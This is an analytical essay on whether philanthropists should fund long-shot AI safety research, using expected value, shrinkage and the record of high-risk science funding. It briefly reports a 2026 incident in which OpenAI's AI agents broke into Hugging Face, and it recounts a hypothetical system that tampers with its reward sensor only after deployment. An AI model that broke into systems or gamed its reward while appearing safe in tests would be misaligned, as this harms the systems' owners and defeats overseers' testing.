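# Judging Philanthropic Bets on AI Safety by the Record of High-Risk Science Funding

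## The funding decision and the terms it uses

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), through technical research and policy. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The companies that build the most capable systems do some of this work in-house. Much of the rest happens in nonprofits and universities, and philanthropists pay for a large part of it. They have done so for roughly a decade, in comparatively small amounts until 2026, when the amounts became very large.

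A donor with, say, $160 million to give in December 2026 can put it into another large alignment grant or into work whose results evaluators can measure within a few years, such as malaria prevention, the usual example. The alignment grant may well produce nothing, and even if it produces something important, the donor may never be able to tell. People who choose alignment anyway often appeal to the history of science funding, in which some agencies and foundations backed improbable projects and got discoveries that more than made up for the failures. How much that history should reassure a donor depends on exactly what it records.

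### Who is paying, and how much

The largest established funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, although Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre on philanthropy, that other donors supplied over $200 million in 2025. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its 2025 spending on all causes, including global health and farm animals, was just over $1 billion, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The AI figures are commitments,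 which grantees often receive over several years. Redwood Research, a technical safety group, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and the research group Epoch AI $68 million over three.

Its biggest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a nonprofit led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Resolution was founded in June 2026 and the grant was announced in the second week of July. Resolution's announcement splits the $160 million into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Its stated purpose is to speed up progress towards "higher-confidence alignment", or else to find evidence of why alignment is hard.

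The conditions on the $52 million concern inputs, so outsiders will learn from its release whether Resolution grew and found uses for more computing power, but very little about whether the research worked. A discovery that alignment is hard would also count as a success. That seems right, since such a discovery would be very useful to people deciding whether to build more powerful systems, but it leaves unclear what would count as a failure.

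Coefficient Giving also funds the donor's other option, global health. In the same month, it raised its commitment to GiveWell, a grantmaker that works mainly in that field, to $1 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is much richer but has only begun to spend. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That year it gave away about $41 million, or roughly one dollar for every four thousand it held. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the following year for life sciences, jobs, "AI resilience" and community programmes. Some of that money was the first part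 of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that by early December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million.

Only part of this money is for AI safety, and only part of that is for alignment. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, the head of the resilience programme, put its first grants at more than $130 million and listed the programme's four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models themselves, and AI's effects on young people. Alignment research belongs under model safety, for which neither Taylor nor Zaremba gives a separate sum.

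The largest pool of potential funding is still mostly unavailable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) sorted the giving that may follow into three channels. The values given for these channels are based on different share prices because the stock moved so much in its first days.

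| Channel | Approximate value | How firm it is | When money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company's shares | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Anthropic has already contributed the shares | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $23 billion plus $53 billion at $95 a share | Pledges under a company programme | For most holders, after a lockup of up to 180 days |
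| Seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112 billion at $83 a share | Voluntary, revocable and not legally binding | After a lockup of up to 365 days, with some shares free around day 180 |

Nobody knows how much of this money will reach AI safety. The co-founders have not settled on recipients, and the nonprofits hoping for employees' money work on causes ranging from global health to animal welfare. But a small share would be enough to change the field. At a share price of $87.64, the fund and the employee channel together were worth about $144 billion, and one percent of that is more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2024 and 2025 combined.

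Forecasts of the annual flow are even rougher. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the wealth of the leading US AI companies could add $37 billion a year to intended giving. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, gave a figure of about $40 billion in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), assuming donors spent a tenth of their assets each year. Berger used Ransohoff's model, so his figure is not an independent estimate.

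Governments and companies contribute smaller sums. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million in total support and has made its first 60 grants. OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the programme in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Some groups have several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit.

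Much of this money comes from stakes in AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of these companies is coming to depend on their valuations. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock, and the new Anthropic donors' wealth is Anthropic stock. Moskovitz was an early Anthropic investor, though he and his wife moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025. If AI shares fell sharply, several safety funders could lose wealth at the same time.

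### Expected value, heavy tails, counterfactuals and selection

The usual argument for funding an unlikely project rests on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a proven programme has a 90 percent chance of doing 100 units of good, and a research grant costing the same has a 1 percent chance of doing 20,000. If each otherwise does nothing, the programme's expected value is 90 and the grant's is 200. Berger used this reasoning when he told Smith why his organisation first became interested in AI, describing "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

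The 1 percent estimate may be too high, and if the true chance is below 0.45 percent, the proven programme has the higher expected value. A run of failed grants would not settle the question. The chance of 100 straight failures is 37 percent if each grant has a 1 percent chance of success, and 74 percent if each has a 0.3 percent chance, so such a run would be only limited evidence for the lower figure. Some research could also do harm, for instance by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. If the same grant also has a 0.6 percent chance of doing 20,000 units of damage, its expected value drops from 200 to 80. Doubt about whether a grant's effect is good or bad, and not merely about its size, is called sign uncertainty.

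Outcomes have a heavy-tailed distribution when a few extreme cases make up much of the total. For example, out of 100 grants, 90 might achieve nothing, nine might achieve 10 units each and one might achieve 910. The average is 10, but a single grant supplies 91 percent of the total. A funder that made 20 of these grants, chosen at random, would have a four-in-five chance of missing the most successful one, which would leave its average at about 0.9. If its 20 included that grant, its average would be about 46. Hardly any funder's own results would come near the true average of 10. Most would look worse than their method deserves, while the lucky minority that people remember would look far better.

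A counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant. Suppose a laboratory receives a $10 million grant and makes 12 useful findings. Without the grant, it would have raised $6 million elsewhere and made eight of them. The grant's contribution is then four findings, plus whatever good the other funder did with its freed $6 million. Berger told Smith that the infrastructure Redwood represents "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". This counterfactual claim is plausible, though Berger heads the organisation that paid. The counterfactual is harder to judge for a new donor in 2026. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing that keeps it from doing more, so an outsider may add very little by funding a group that Coefficient Giving would have funded anyway, but may add a lot by finding and vetting good groups that its staff never had time to look at. Coefficient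 Giving also argues that money is worth more to an organisation now than in two years, because hiring and planning take time. If so, even a grant that only arrives earlier than another funder's would have some effect.

Selection effects, the easiest of these problems to miss, are differences in results that come from who was chosen and not from what the funding did. Suppose strong researchers make a breakthrough 20 percent of the time and ordinary researchers 5 percent of the time, whoever funds them. A funder who is good at identifying strong researchers picks 40 of them and 10 ordinary ones, and can expect 8.5 breakthroughs. A comparison group of 50 rejected applicants contains 10 strong researchers and 40 ordinary ones, and can expect four. The funded group does more than twice as well even though the money changed nothing. Evaluators try to remove this difference with a matched comparison,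 which sets funded people beside others who looked similar beforehand, or by studying near-miss applicants, who fell just below the funding line. Neither method fully removes it if the funder saw something in the applicants that the data don't show.

### Three things people call a track record

When donors say that bold funding has a good track record, they may mean the record of a funding method, a particular funder, or a field, and each claim needs its own evidence.

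A funding method is a set of rules for giving money, such as long grants, freedom to change direction and tolerance of early failure. Evidence for a method comes from comparing similar people under different rules. The best-known comparison is between biologists with long, flexible support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) and biologists with ordinary grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Researchers try to remove selection effects from such comparisons, because differences between the people chosen can be mistaken for effects of the rules.

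A donor judging a funder's record wants to know, among other things, how well the funder selects people. A foundation that reliably finds neglected people and gives them what they could not get elsewhere is doing its job well, even if its grant rules are ordinary. But picking people who would have succeeded anyway adds nothing, so the donor also has to consider how grantees would have done without the foundation's support.

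A field's record, by contrast, is whether work on a problem has reduced it, no matter who did or funded the work. Alignment could advance because of research inside the AI companies even if every outside grant was wasted, or it could stall even if a shrewd funder backed the best groups available.

Success in one kind of record therefore does not imply success in another. If long grants helped established biologists, that is some reason to use them elsewhere, but it is no evidence that a given AI funder chooses well or that money can solve alignment. A funder's good results in global health, where it can count deaths and cases, are weak evidence about its judgement in fields where it cannot measure results this way. Even one funder's record in one field can become outdated. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides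 the main investigator, and most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its earlier AI grants, whatever they achieved, came from a slower process that awarded smaller sums.

Berger's assessment shows how easily the meanings are confused. He told Smith that the last couple of years of AI progress make the early bets look "quite prescient". In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the incident. Coefficient Giving had helped Redwood get started and had granted it $36 million the previous November. This is decent evidence that the funder foresaw a problem and that a group it backed was competent and useful when the problem occurred. But it is one success, which the funder picked afterwards from a large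 portfolio. A forecast that AI would become dangerous can also come true without the grants having made AI any safer.

Donors who accept all of this still disagree about the $160 million. Some would fund the long shot, an approach called hits-based giving, because they think a few enormous successes can make up for all the failures. Others would fund the proven work, because they think a small probability that nobody can check is a weak reason to pass over people the same money would very likely help. A third group would first spend some of the money testing funding methods, for example by randomly assigning different kinds of grant to similar applicants and tracking what each group produces.

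## The case for funding long shots

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, made the case for hits-based giving in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, where he and Cari Tuna had to approve every grant recommendation. He was willing to support work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail if its expected value was high enough, and he suspected that much of the best philanthropy fits that description.

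Karnofsky regarded a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 premature deaths as exactly as good as one with a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Because he didn't value risk for its own sake, he needed reasons to think that the long shots a donor can find often have a higher expected value than the safe options.

### Why a portfolio of failures could come out ahead

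Karnofsky argued that one enormous philanthropic success would make up for a large number of failures. His examples included the research behind the Green Revolution in farming and the contraceptive pill, and he compared such giving to venture capital, where a few companies supply most of the returns. The examples may reflect survivorship bias, since people remember the gambles that worked. Karnofsky replied in a footnote that they didn't come from a huge pool, because each donor would probably have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue even before making the gift. That helps somewhat, but it doesn't show how many other gambles those donors lost, or how many issues had prominent donors and no success. The venture capital comparison is also imperfect, because an investor can lose only the stake, but a grant can do harm that outweighs the money spent.

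A good long shot could go unfunded because neither companies nor governments are well suited to work that may take decades to pay off or whose merits only a specialist can see. Companies need profits, and governments have to justify their spending to voters. *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving's current statement of the approach, adds that an idea with strong evidence, expert agreement and obvious appeal probably has plenty of money already. But bad ideas go unfunded too, and Karnofsky recognised that a funder who backs what others passed over may end up with projects that were rejected for good reasons.

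Private donors can also accept failures that a public agency would struggle to defend. This matters because a portfolio of long shots has to be large. If each grant has a 1 percent chance of a big success, a funder needs about 300 grants to have a 95 percent chance of at least one. Some funders work on roughly this scale. Berger reported that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025, worth $157 million in total. The Resolution grant commits slightly more money than that to one organisation. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the group will work on several research areas and regrant a little of the money. This spreads the risk somewhat, but the whole grant still depends on the same leaders.

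The argument also needs funders who can recognise promising work that others have missed, and I think most of the weight falls here.

Karnofsky's ideal was to find a trusted specialist who is excited about someone with an unusual approach and has already thought through the objections. He admitted that he didn't know enough about the donors behind past successes to say with much confidence what they did right. A funder needs some skill at choosing to do better than the average of all available long shots, which could be very poor. A skilled funder's portfolio can beat a safe one even though most of its grants fail.

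### One hundred grants

Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $1 million each. Ninety-five achieve nothing, four are worth exactly what they cost, and one is worth 300 times its cost. The funder has spent $100 million and produced $304 million of value, nearly 99 percent of it from a single grant. A safe portfolio that produced $2 of value per dollar would have yielded $200 million.

| Change to the example | Total value | Value per dollar |
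|---|---|---|
| None | $304 million | $3.04 |
| The four modest grants achieve nothing | $300 million | $3.00 |
| The four modest grants are worth twice their cost | $308 million | $3.08 |
| The big success is worth 100 times its cost | $104 million | $1.04 |
| The big success achieves nothing | $4 million | $0.04 |

Mistakes about the modest grants hardly matter, but the big success has to be worth at least 196 times its cost for the portfolio to match the safe one. An evaluator could easily overstate its value threefold, which would reverse the verdict once corrected, for example by crediting the grant with work that several funders paid for or by ignoring the chance that someone else would have funded it.

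Even a funder that values a success correctly will be unsure whether to continue. A method that averages one big success per 100 grants will produce exactly one in 37 percent of 100-grant portfolios. A method that averages one per 300 will do so in 24 percent, though its average portfolio is worth only about $104 million. One success in 100 grants is therefore weak evidence that the funder has the better method.

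### Practices the approach rejects

Karnofsky listed several habits that he thought were sound for much decision-making but wrong for this kind of giving. For each one, he asked whether it would systematically discourage the biggest successes imaginable.

He rejected the demand for strong evidence because producing it usually takes a sustained and well-funded effort. A funder who insists on it will mostly back ideas that others have already explored and funded. Policy work and scientific research are also hard to test in advance. He also dropped the requirement that a project have a high probability of success, because showing this usually takes strong evidence.

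He wanted to know what experts thought without deferring to them. Following the consensus tends to lead a funder away from neglected causes, and paying for the early work that eventually changes the consensus could be a great success. He would still have worried if no experienced person agreed with him. He also accepted controversy, because neglected causes often face hostile social norms or well-organised opponents.

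Karnofsky also feared that if staff had to justify grants fully in writing to the public, they would avoid complicated cases and drift towards causes that are easy to explain, which tend to be popular already. Staff therefore recommended grants in internal documents, and colleagues prepared public versions after the decision-makers had approved the basic ideas. The organisation still aimed to publish the main pros and cons, the key premises and the process it had followed.

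Karnofsky also chose not to put very high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. He shared a house with friends from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, and some of his staff were friends with potential grantees. Excluding friends would have deprived him of some of the advice he valued most, and if a few projects supply most of the value, missing one of them is a serious loss. His safeguards were to disclose relationships to decision-makers and to seek out counterarguments and people without conflicts.

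Each of these reasons is plausible, but together they remove most of the ways an outsider could tell a far-sighted funder from an overconfident one. Karnofsky largely conceded this. He expected many outsiders to see speculation and thin evidence, and he accepted a real risk that they would be right. He also warned that the public write-ups would not always give readers enough reason to trust the organisation if they didn't already. He thought a funder could distinguish itself from an arrogant one by stating its doubts, studying objections and keeping to ordinary ethics. These practices are worth checking for, but a funder can follow all three and still choose badly.

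### What changed after 2016

Coefficient Giving has kept the $1 million comparison and most of the argument, but it is now more cautious about new grants. It suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants even when a riskier one looks better in theory. Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy is likely to fail, but Coefficient Giving now expects many of its grants to perform about as well as predicted, with some achieving nothing and a few doing a disproportionate share of the good.

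Its staff forecast each grant's odds of success and track the forecasts. They also turn down projects when they aren't sure what success would look like, a rule that fits poorly with the broad aims of the Resolution grant. Karnofsky's defences of controversy, close social ties and incomplete written justification no longer appear.

Coefficient Giving has become less cautious in its use of history. Karnofsky wrote that his stories would support the approach "if accurate", and noted that he had chosen them for the size of their effects, whether good or bad. The current statement omits those caveats and the footnote on survivorship bias. It also replaces the conservative legal movement in the United States, one of the original examples, with the polio vaccine. That makes the list more appealing, but removes an example that clearly showed a donor can have an enormous effect that many people regret.

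The organisation now also cites successes of its own. It backed campaigns against cages for farm animals, a movement to allow more housebuilding, and the protein-design laboratory of David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. None of these is from AI safety. The disappointments it lists include malaria research that has yet to save lives and advocacy that failed to secure most of the proposed pandemic-preparedness funding.

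### Why AI safety seemed to fit

Open Philanthropy chose causes by their importance, neglectedness (how little others were doing) and tractability (how much extra work could help). In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky applied these criteria to AI and made it a major priority.

The case for importance rested on transformative AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined this as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of its arriving within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He feared that authoritarians or terrorists might misuse it, and that a very capable system might cause a catastrophe by pursuing a badly specified goal. He didn't think such an accident was likely overall, but he judged the stakes high enough to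 outweigh the low odds.

The field also looked neglected. A few organisations worked on these risks, most of them connected to effective altruism. Elon Musk had been the main funder of one research programme but was now concentrating on OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because transformative AI might be more than a century away, and by then the research of 2016 might be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because he had come to take a 20-year timescale seriously, and partly because researchers had described concrete problems to him. For example, a system trained to maximise a reward signal might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and might do so only after deployment, having seemed safe in tests. Even if early research on such problems led nowhere, it could draw in people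 who would be useful later.

Before deciding, Open Philanthropy held 25 conversations with AI researchers and found fewer strong sceptics than it expected. But a few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably understated scepticism in the field.

The largest gap in the case is that Karnofsky gave no figure for how far philanthropy could reduce the danger. His 10 percent is only the chance of transformative AI. Suppose that, if it arrives, there is a 10 percent chance that it kills all eight billion people alive. A grant programme would then save 8,000 lives in expectation if it removed one part in 10,000 of the total risk, but only 80 if it removed one part in a million. The 2016 argument provides no basis for choosing between those numbers. Karnofsky also thought it would be easy to do harm, for instance by provoking premature regulation,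 and called the decision highly debatable.

### Whether the field is still neglected

Money for AI safety is much less scarce now. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest based partly on guesses, gives figures totalling about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total. But Stan reported that the organisation expected to give $2 billion to all causes that year, about half of it through GiveWell, leaving about $1 billion for everything else. The bulletin's figure for Coefficient Giving may therefore be too high, or may include commitments that grantees will receive later.

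*AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) argued that the field was still underfunded by comparing it with climate philanthropy. Climate giving totalled $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times as much as AI safety giving in 2024. If climate giving has stayed level, the ratio would be between five and eight on the bulletin's figures for 2026. The comparison was never very informative, because a smaller field may also have fewer good projects to fund.

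Some of the new money is unspent because there are too few staff to direct it. In a May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated that a new colleague would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if the position went unfilled, the money would usually stay unspent for another year. A commenter objected that five existing groups could each use another $10 million well. The grantmaker replied that some good groups wanted other funders, some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and others were waiting for staff to assess them.

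Many possible projects also have nobody to run them. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* gives examples such as policy work in neglected countries and better specifications for how AI models should behave. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving was recruiting founders through *Project Tailwind*.

A field may neglect long shots even when it has plenty of money. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that jobs and funding in AI safety discourage ambitious research. A researcher posting as Buck replied that one ambitious direction, working out what happens inside neural networks, had probably been bad for the field because its researchers could have done something more useful. On that view, the main loss from a failed long shot is researchers' time, which doesn't appear in a donor's accounts.

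Funding could also become scarce again. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how exposed the field was to an 80 percent fall in the leading AI companies' valuations or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted would have put the chance of such a fall above 10 percent. Another comment was that safety funding might be worth much less after such a fall.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy warned against making grants that another funder is better suited to make. Few AI safety projects had another obvious funder then, but established alignment groups can now turn to Coefficient Giving. A new donor therefore has a better case for backing unfashionable research, projects that still need a founder, or policy groups that need independence from one dominant funder. In 2025 Coefficient Giving estimated that the grants it could recommend to outside donors were typically two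 to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants made by Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient Giving was seeking co-funders, however, and its estimate predates most of the new money.

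## The case for preferring proven work

Four years before he made the case for hits-based giving, Karnofsky leaned towards projects that were likely to succeed. GiveWell was starting a new arm, which later became Open Philanthropy, to consider projects of any kind, including some without strong evidence. In *Trading Off Upside vs. Track Record*, Karnofsky (2012) weighed a project's upside, meaning its chance of an enormous effect, against its likelihood of success. He found the likelihood of success much easier to judge, and he preferred a project with only a high likelihood of success to one with only upside.

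Karnofsky's evidence came from business, where investors try hard to spot upside and often fail. A year after starting Facebook, its founder still described it as a network for colleges. The investment firm Union Square Ventures liked Airbnb's team and product but turned the company down because it wasn't sure how big Airbnb would get. Karnofsky had no experience of venture capital and offered this only as an impression. Still, donors seem unlikely to do better, since they don't have a share price to learn from.

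He therefore put little weight on estimates of how much good a project might do, and looked for projects that would adapt to real-world feedback. He could still imagine funding a project with no record if it had high upside, strong people, room for more money and a plan for learning as it went. He also saw promise in approaches that had worked on a small scale and needed another trial before expanding. For alignment, this would mean making a modest grant and reviewing the findings before making a large one. The Resolution grant doesn't follow that order, since even its conditional $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs rather than on findings.

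### Marking down a high estimate

Karnofsky had already given a more mathematical reason for caution in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He was replying to donors who multiply several rough guesses together, get an enormous figure for the good a charity does per dollar, and give based on that figure. He argued that even donors who believe their estimate is as likely to be too low as too high should expect the true figure to be lower when the estimate is very high, because very good charities are rare and large errors are common.

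He compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary average reviews to each beer's real ones. If each imaginary review gave 3.66, the site's average, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70. Statisticians call this adjustment towards the average "shrinkage".

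Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the rule for GiveWell in the case where true values and errors both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

best guess = (*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

Here *m* is the typical value, *s* is the standard deviation of true values around it, *x* is the estimate and *e* is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The best guess stays close to *m* when options differ little or the estimate is very noisy. Stanford's *Regression to the mean* applies the formula to athletes, whose results over 10 shots are a noisier guide to ability than results over 100.

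Grants can differ in value by factors of hundreds or thousands, so it makes sense to apply the formula to powers of ten, where 1 becomes 0 and 1,000 becomes 3. Suppose a typical grant is worth 1 and the spread is 0.5, which puts about two-thirds of grants between a third and three times the typical value. An analyst estimates that a new grant is worth 1,000, with an error of 1, so the estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low. The formula gives (0/0.25 + 3/1) ÷ (1/0.25 + 1/1), which is 0.6. The best guess is therefore 10 to the power of 0.6, or about 4 times the typical value.

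| Error in the estimate (powers of ten) | Weight on the estimate | Best guess (midpoint) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 251 | 287 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 32 | 44 |
| 1 | 20% | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 6% | 1.5 | 2.8 |

The last column is higher because the midpoint understates the average when a few possible values are very large. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, made this point. The expected value is the right figure for a donor who wants to do the most good on average, but at 6.8 it is still a small fraction of the estimate of 1,000. Cutting that estimate by 90 percent to be safe would leave 100, about 15 times too high.

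Karnofsky went further with Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm a vast number of people. He assumed that the donor's usual actions have an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the stranger's claim implies a value of *X* with a standard deviation also equal to *X*. The adjusted value is then *X*/(*X*² + 1), which is about 0.1 when *X* is 10 and 0.01 when *X* is 100, so under these assumptions a bigger claim deserves less weight in the donor's decision.

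Noise also makes the best speculative projects hard to find, even if speculative projects are better on average. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results*, imagined two sets of 1,000 health programmes, with trials three times as noisy in the second set as in the first. Even if the second set's programmes are one standard deviation better on average, the programme that looks best after shrinkage (adjusting noisy estimates toward the average) will probably come from the first. A donor choosing a few projects from a long list should therefore care a lot about how well each one can be measured.

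Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the donors' group Giving What We Can, accepted the need for shrinkage in a comment under the GiveWell post. He pointed out that someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next. But he added that shrinkage corrects how people calculate expected value and is no reason to stop maximising it. That seems right, so shrinkage doesn't rule out hits-based giving. Long shots can still be the best option after the correction, though far fewer will be.

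### What heavy tails change

The correction depends on what the donor believes about grants in general, and nobody has good data on that. Karnofsky admitted he couldn't say whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, health charities or all charities. If the spread in the example were 1 instead of 0.5, the best guess would be about 32 instead of 4.

The shape of the distribution matters even more. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* pointed out that under a normal distribution, a value ten standard deviations above the average is about 10²² times less likely than an average one. Anyone who assumes a normal distribution has therefore almost ruled out enormous successes before looking at any grants. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, an extreme estimate is more likely to reflect a real success.

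*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes this pattern at internet companies, which test thousands of small product changes on their users. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, most changes had little effect and a few outliers produced a large share of the gains. The right correction for Bing's results shrinks modest ones heavily and leaves extreme ones almost unchanged.

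The result for the 1,000-fold grant changes a great deal if some grants are exceptional. Suppose one grant in 100 comes from a class whose typical value is 1,000, with the same spread of 0.5, and the other 99 are as before. An estimate of 1,000 is about 37 times as likely for an exceptional grant as for an ordinary one, so the chance that this grant is exceptional rises from 1 percent to 27 percent, and its expected value is about 460. But if only one grant in 10,000 is exceptional, the expected value is about 13. The reply to Karnofsky is therefore mathematically sound, but it helps a funder only if exceptional grants are common enough.

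Trusting a very high result also requires errors of a known and moderate size. A typical Bing experiment randomly assigns millions of users, so analysts know how much chance could have affected the result. Estimates of an alignment grant's value have no comparable measure of error. When Neyman assumed that the size of the error was itself unknown, very high results became less convincing, because they were more likely to come from a very noisy study. In that model, no result, however high, could raise a programme's expected quality above roughly the 72nd percentile. Neyman left open what happens when both the true values and the errors have heavy tails, which is probably the situation in alignment.

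*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* includes a rough calculation that ruling out an imminent asteroid impact of the kind that killed the dinosaurs, at a cost of roughly $100 million, saved one present life in expectation for every $10,000. It also cites an estimate of eight lives per dollar for AI research, which is 80,000 times as good. The asteroid figure is based on how often such impacts occur. Nobody has a comparable frequency for AI catastrophes, or for research that prevented one, so the AI figure needs far more shrinkage.

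### An attempt to count the hits

In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, Hurford proposed counting exceptional grants to see if they occur often enough to justify the approach. Hurford found hits-based giving plausible but worried that a funder who chose badly would in effect be giving at random and could expect only the average result of its field. The average project in a promising field may do less good than the best-known ways of helping poor people. The success stories might also reflect survivorship bias.

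Hurford suggested taking the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, adding up the value of their greatest successes, and dividing it by their total spending. If the result came close to that of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, Hurford would be "pretty convinced" by the approach. The post offered $1,500 to anyone who could answer the question.

By March 2017 a volunteer had come forward, the payment had risen to $2,000, and Hurford and a colleague had drawn up a fuller plan. The researcher would list the 20 largest funders of foreign aid and score each from 1 (backs proven work) to 5 (backs long shots). The researcher would then take the five largest funders of proven work and the five largest funders of long shots, look at each one's ten biggest grants, and pick two that had probably done the most good and two that looked average. Hurford and the colleague would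 rank the resulting 40 grants without knowing who had funded them. They expected the work to take 70 hours.

Nobody appears to have carried out the study. riceissa (2017), in *hits-based giving project*, began a database of foundations' assets and giving, last active on 1 July 2017. In August Hurford reported that it wasn't feasible to do the study in its existing form, because most large foundations had no public digital records of their grants and the others usually had none from before 2000.

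Even if finished, the study would have left a lot unresolved. Its 40 grants would have come from a pool of 100, only 50 of them from funders of long shots. If one long shot in 100 is a great success, a pool of 50 has a 60 percent chance of containing none, so poor results for those funders would have proved little. Because the researcher would have chosen grants that looked successful, the study also could not have measured how often grants succeed. Hurford's simpler idea of dividing total successes by total spending avoids this selection problem but needs even more data.

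Other attempts have run into similar trouble. GiveWell (2013) concluded that measuring how often philanthropy succeeds in changing policy could take "an enormous, long-term effort", partly because the effects are slow and diffuse. Giving Evidence (2017), a research group that analysed one foundation's grants, urged funders to choose their measures of success when they make a grant and to publish consistent analyses that could reveal patterns across foundations. Without a known hit rate, a funder who claims a high one should have to support the claim with its own records, though the lack of a known rate doesn't show that long shots fail.

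### Trust as a substitute for results

Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, argued that the funders closest to AI safety had not properly checked their own results. In *Effective altruism is self-recommending* (2017), he compared the movement to a child who covers her own behaviour chart with stickers. GiveWell published careful predictions about charities and checked that the charities did the work. But when it measured its own impact, it counted website visits and the money donors gave on its advice, which both measure how much people trusted GiveWell.

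On Hoffman's account, GiveWell's founders then used that trust to move into areas where outsiders could check less. Open Philanthropy funded more speculative work, its estimate of its own effectiveness rose, and its main donor, who relied largely on its judgement, kept paying. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, mainly to influence its priorities, and Karnofsky got a seat on the board. Hoffman saw no record of benefits that would justify each larger request for trust. He compared the pattern to a Ponzi scheme, but he didn't accuse GiveWell of fraud, and he thought it was doing unusually well by the standards of major funders.

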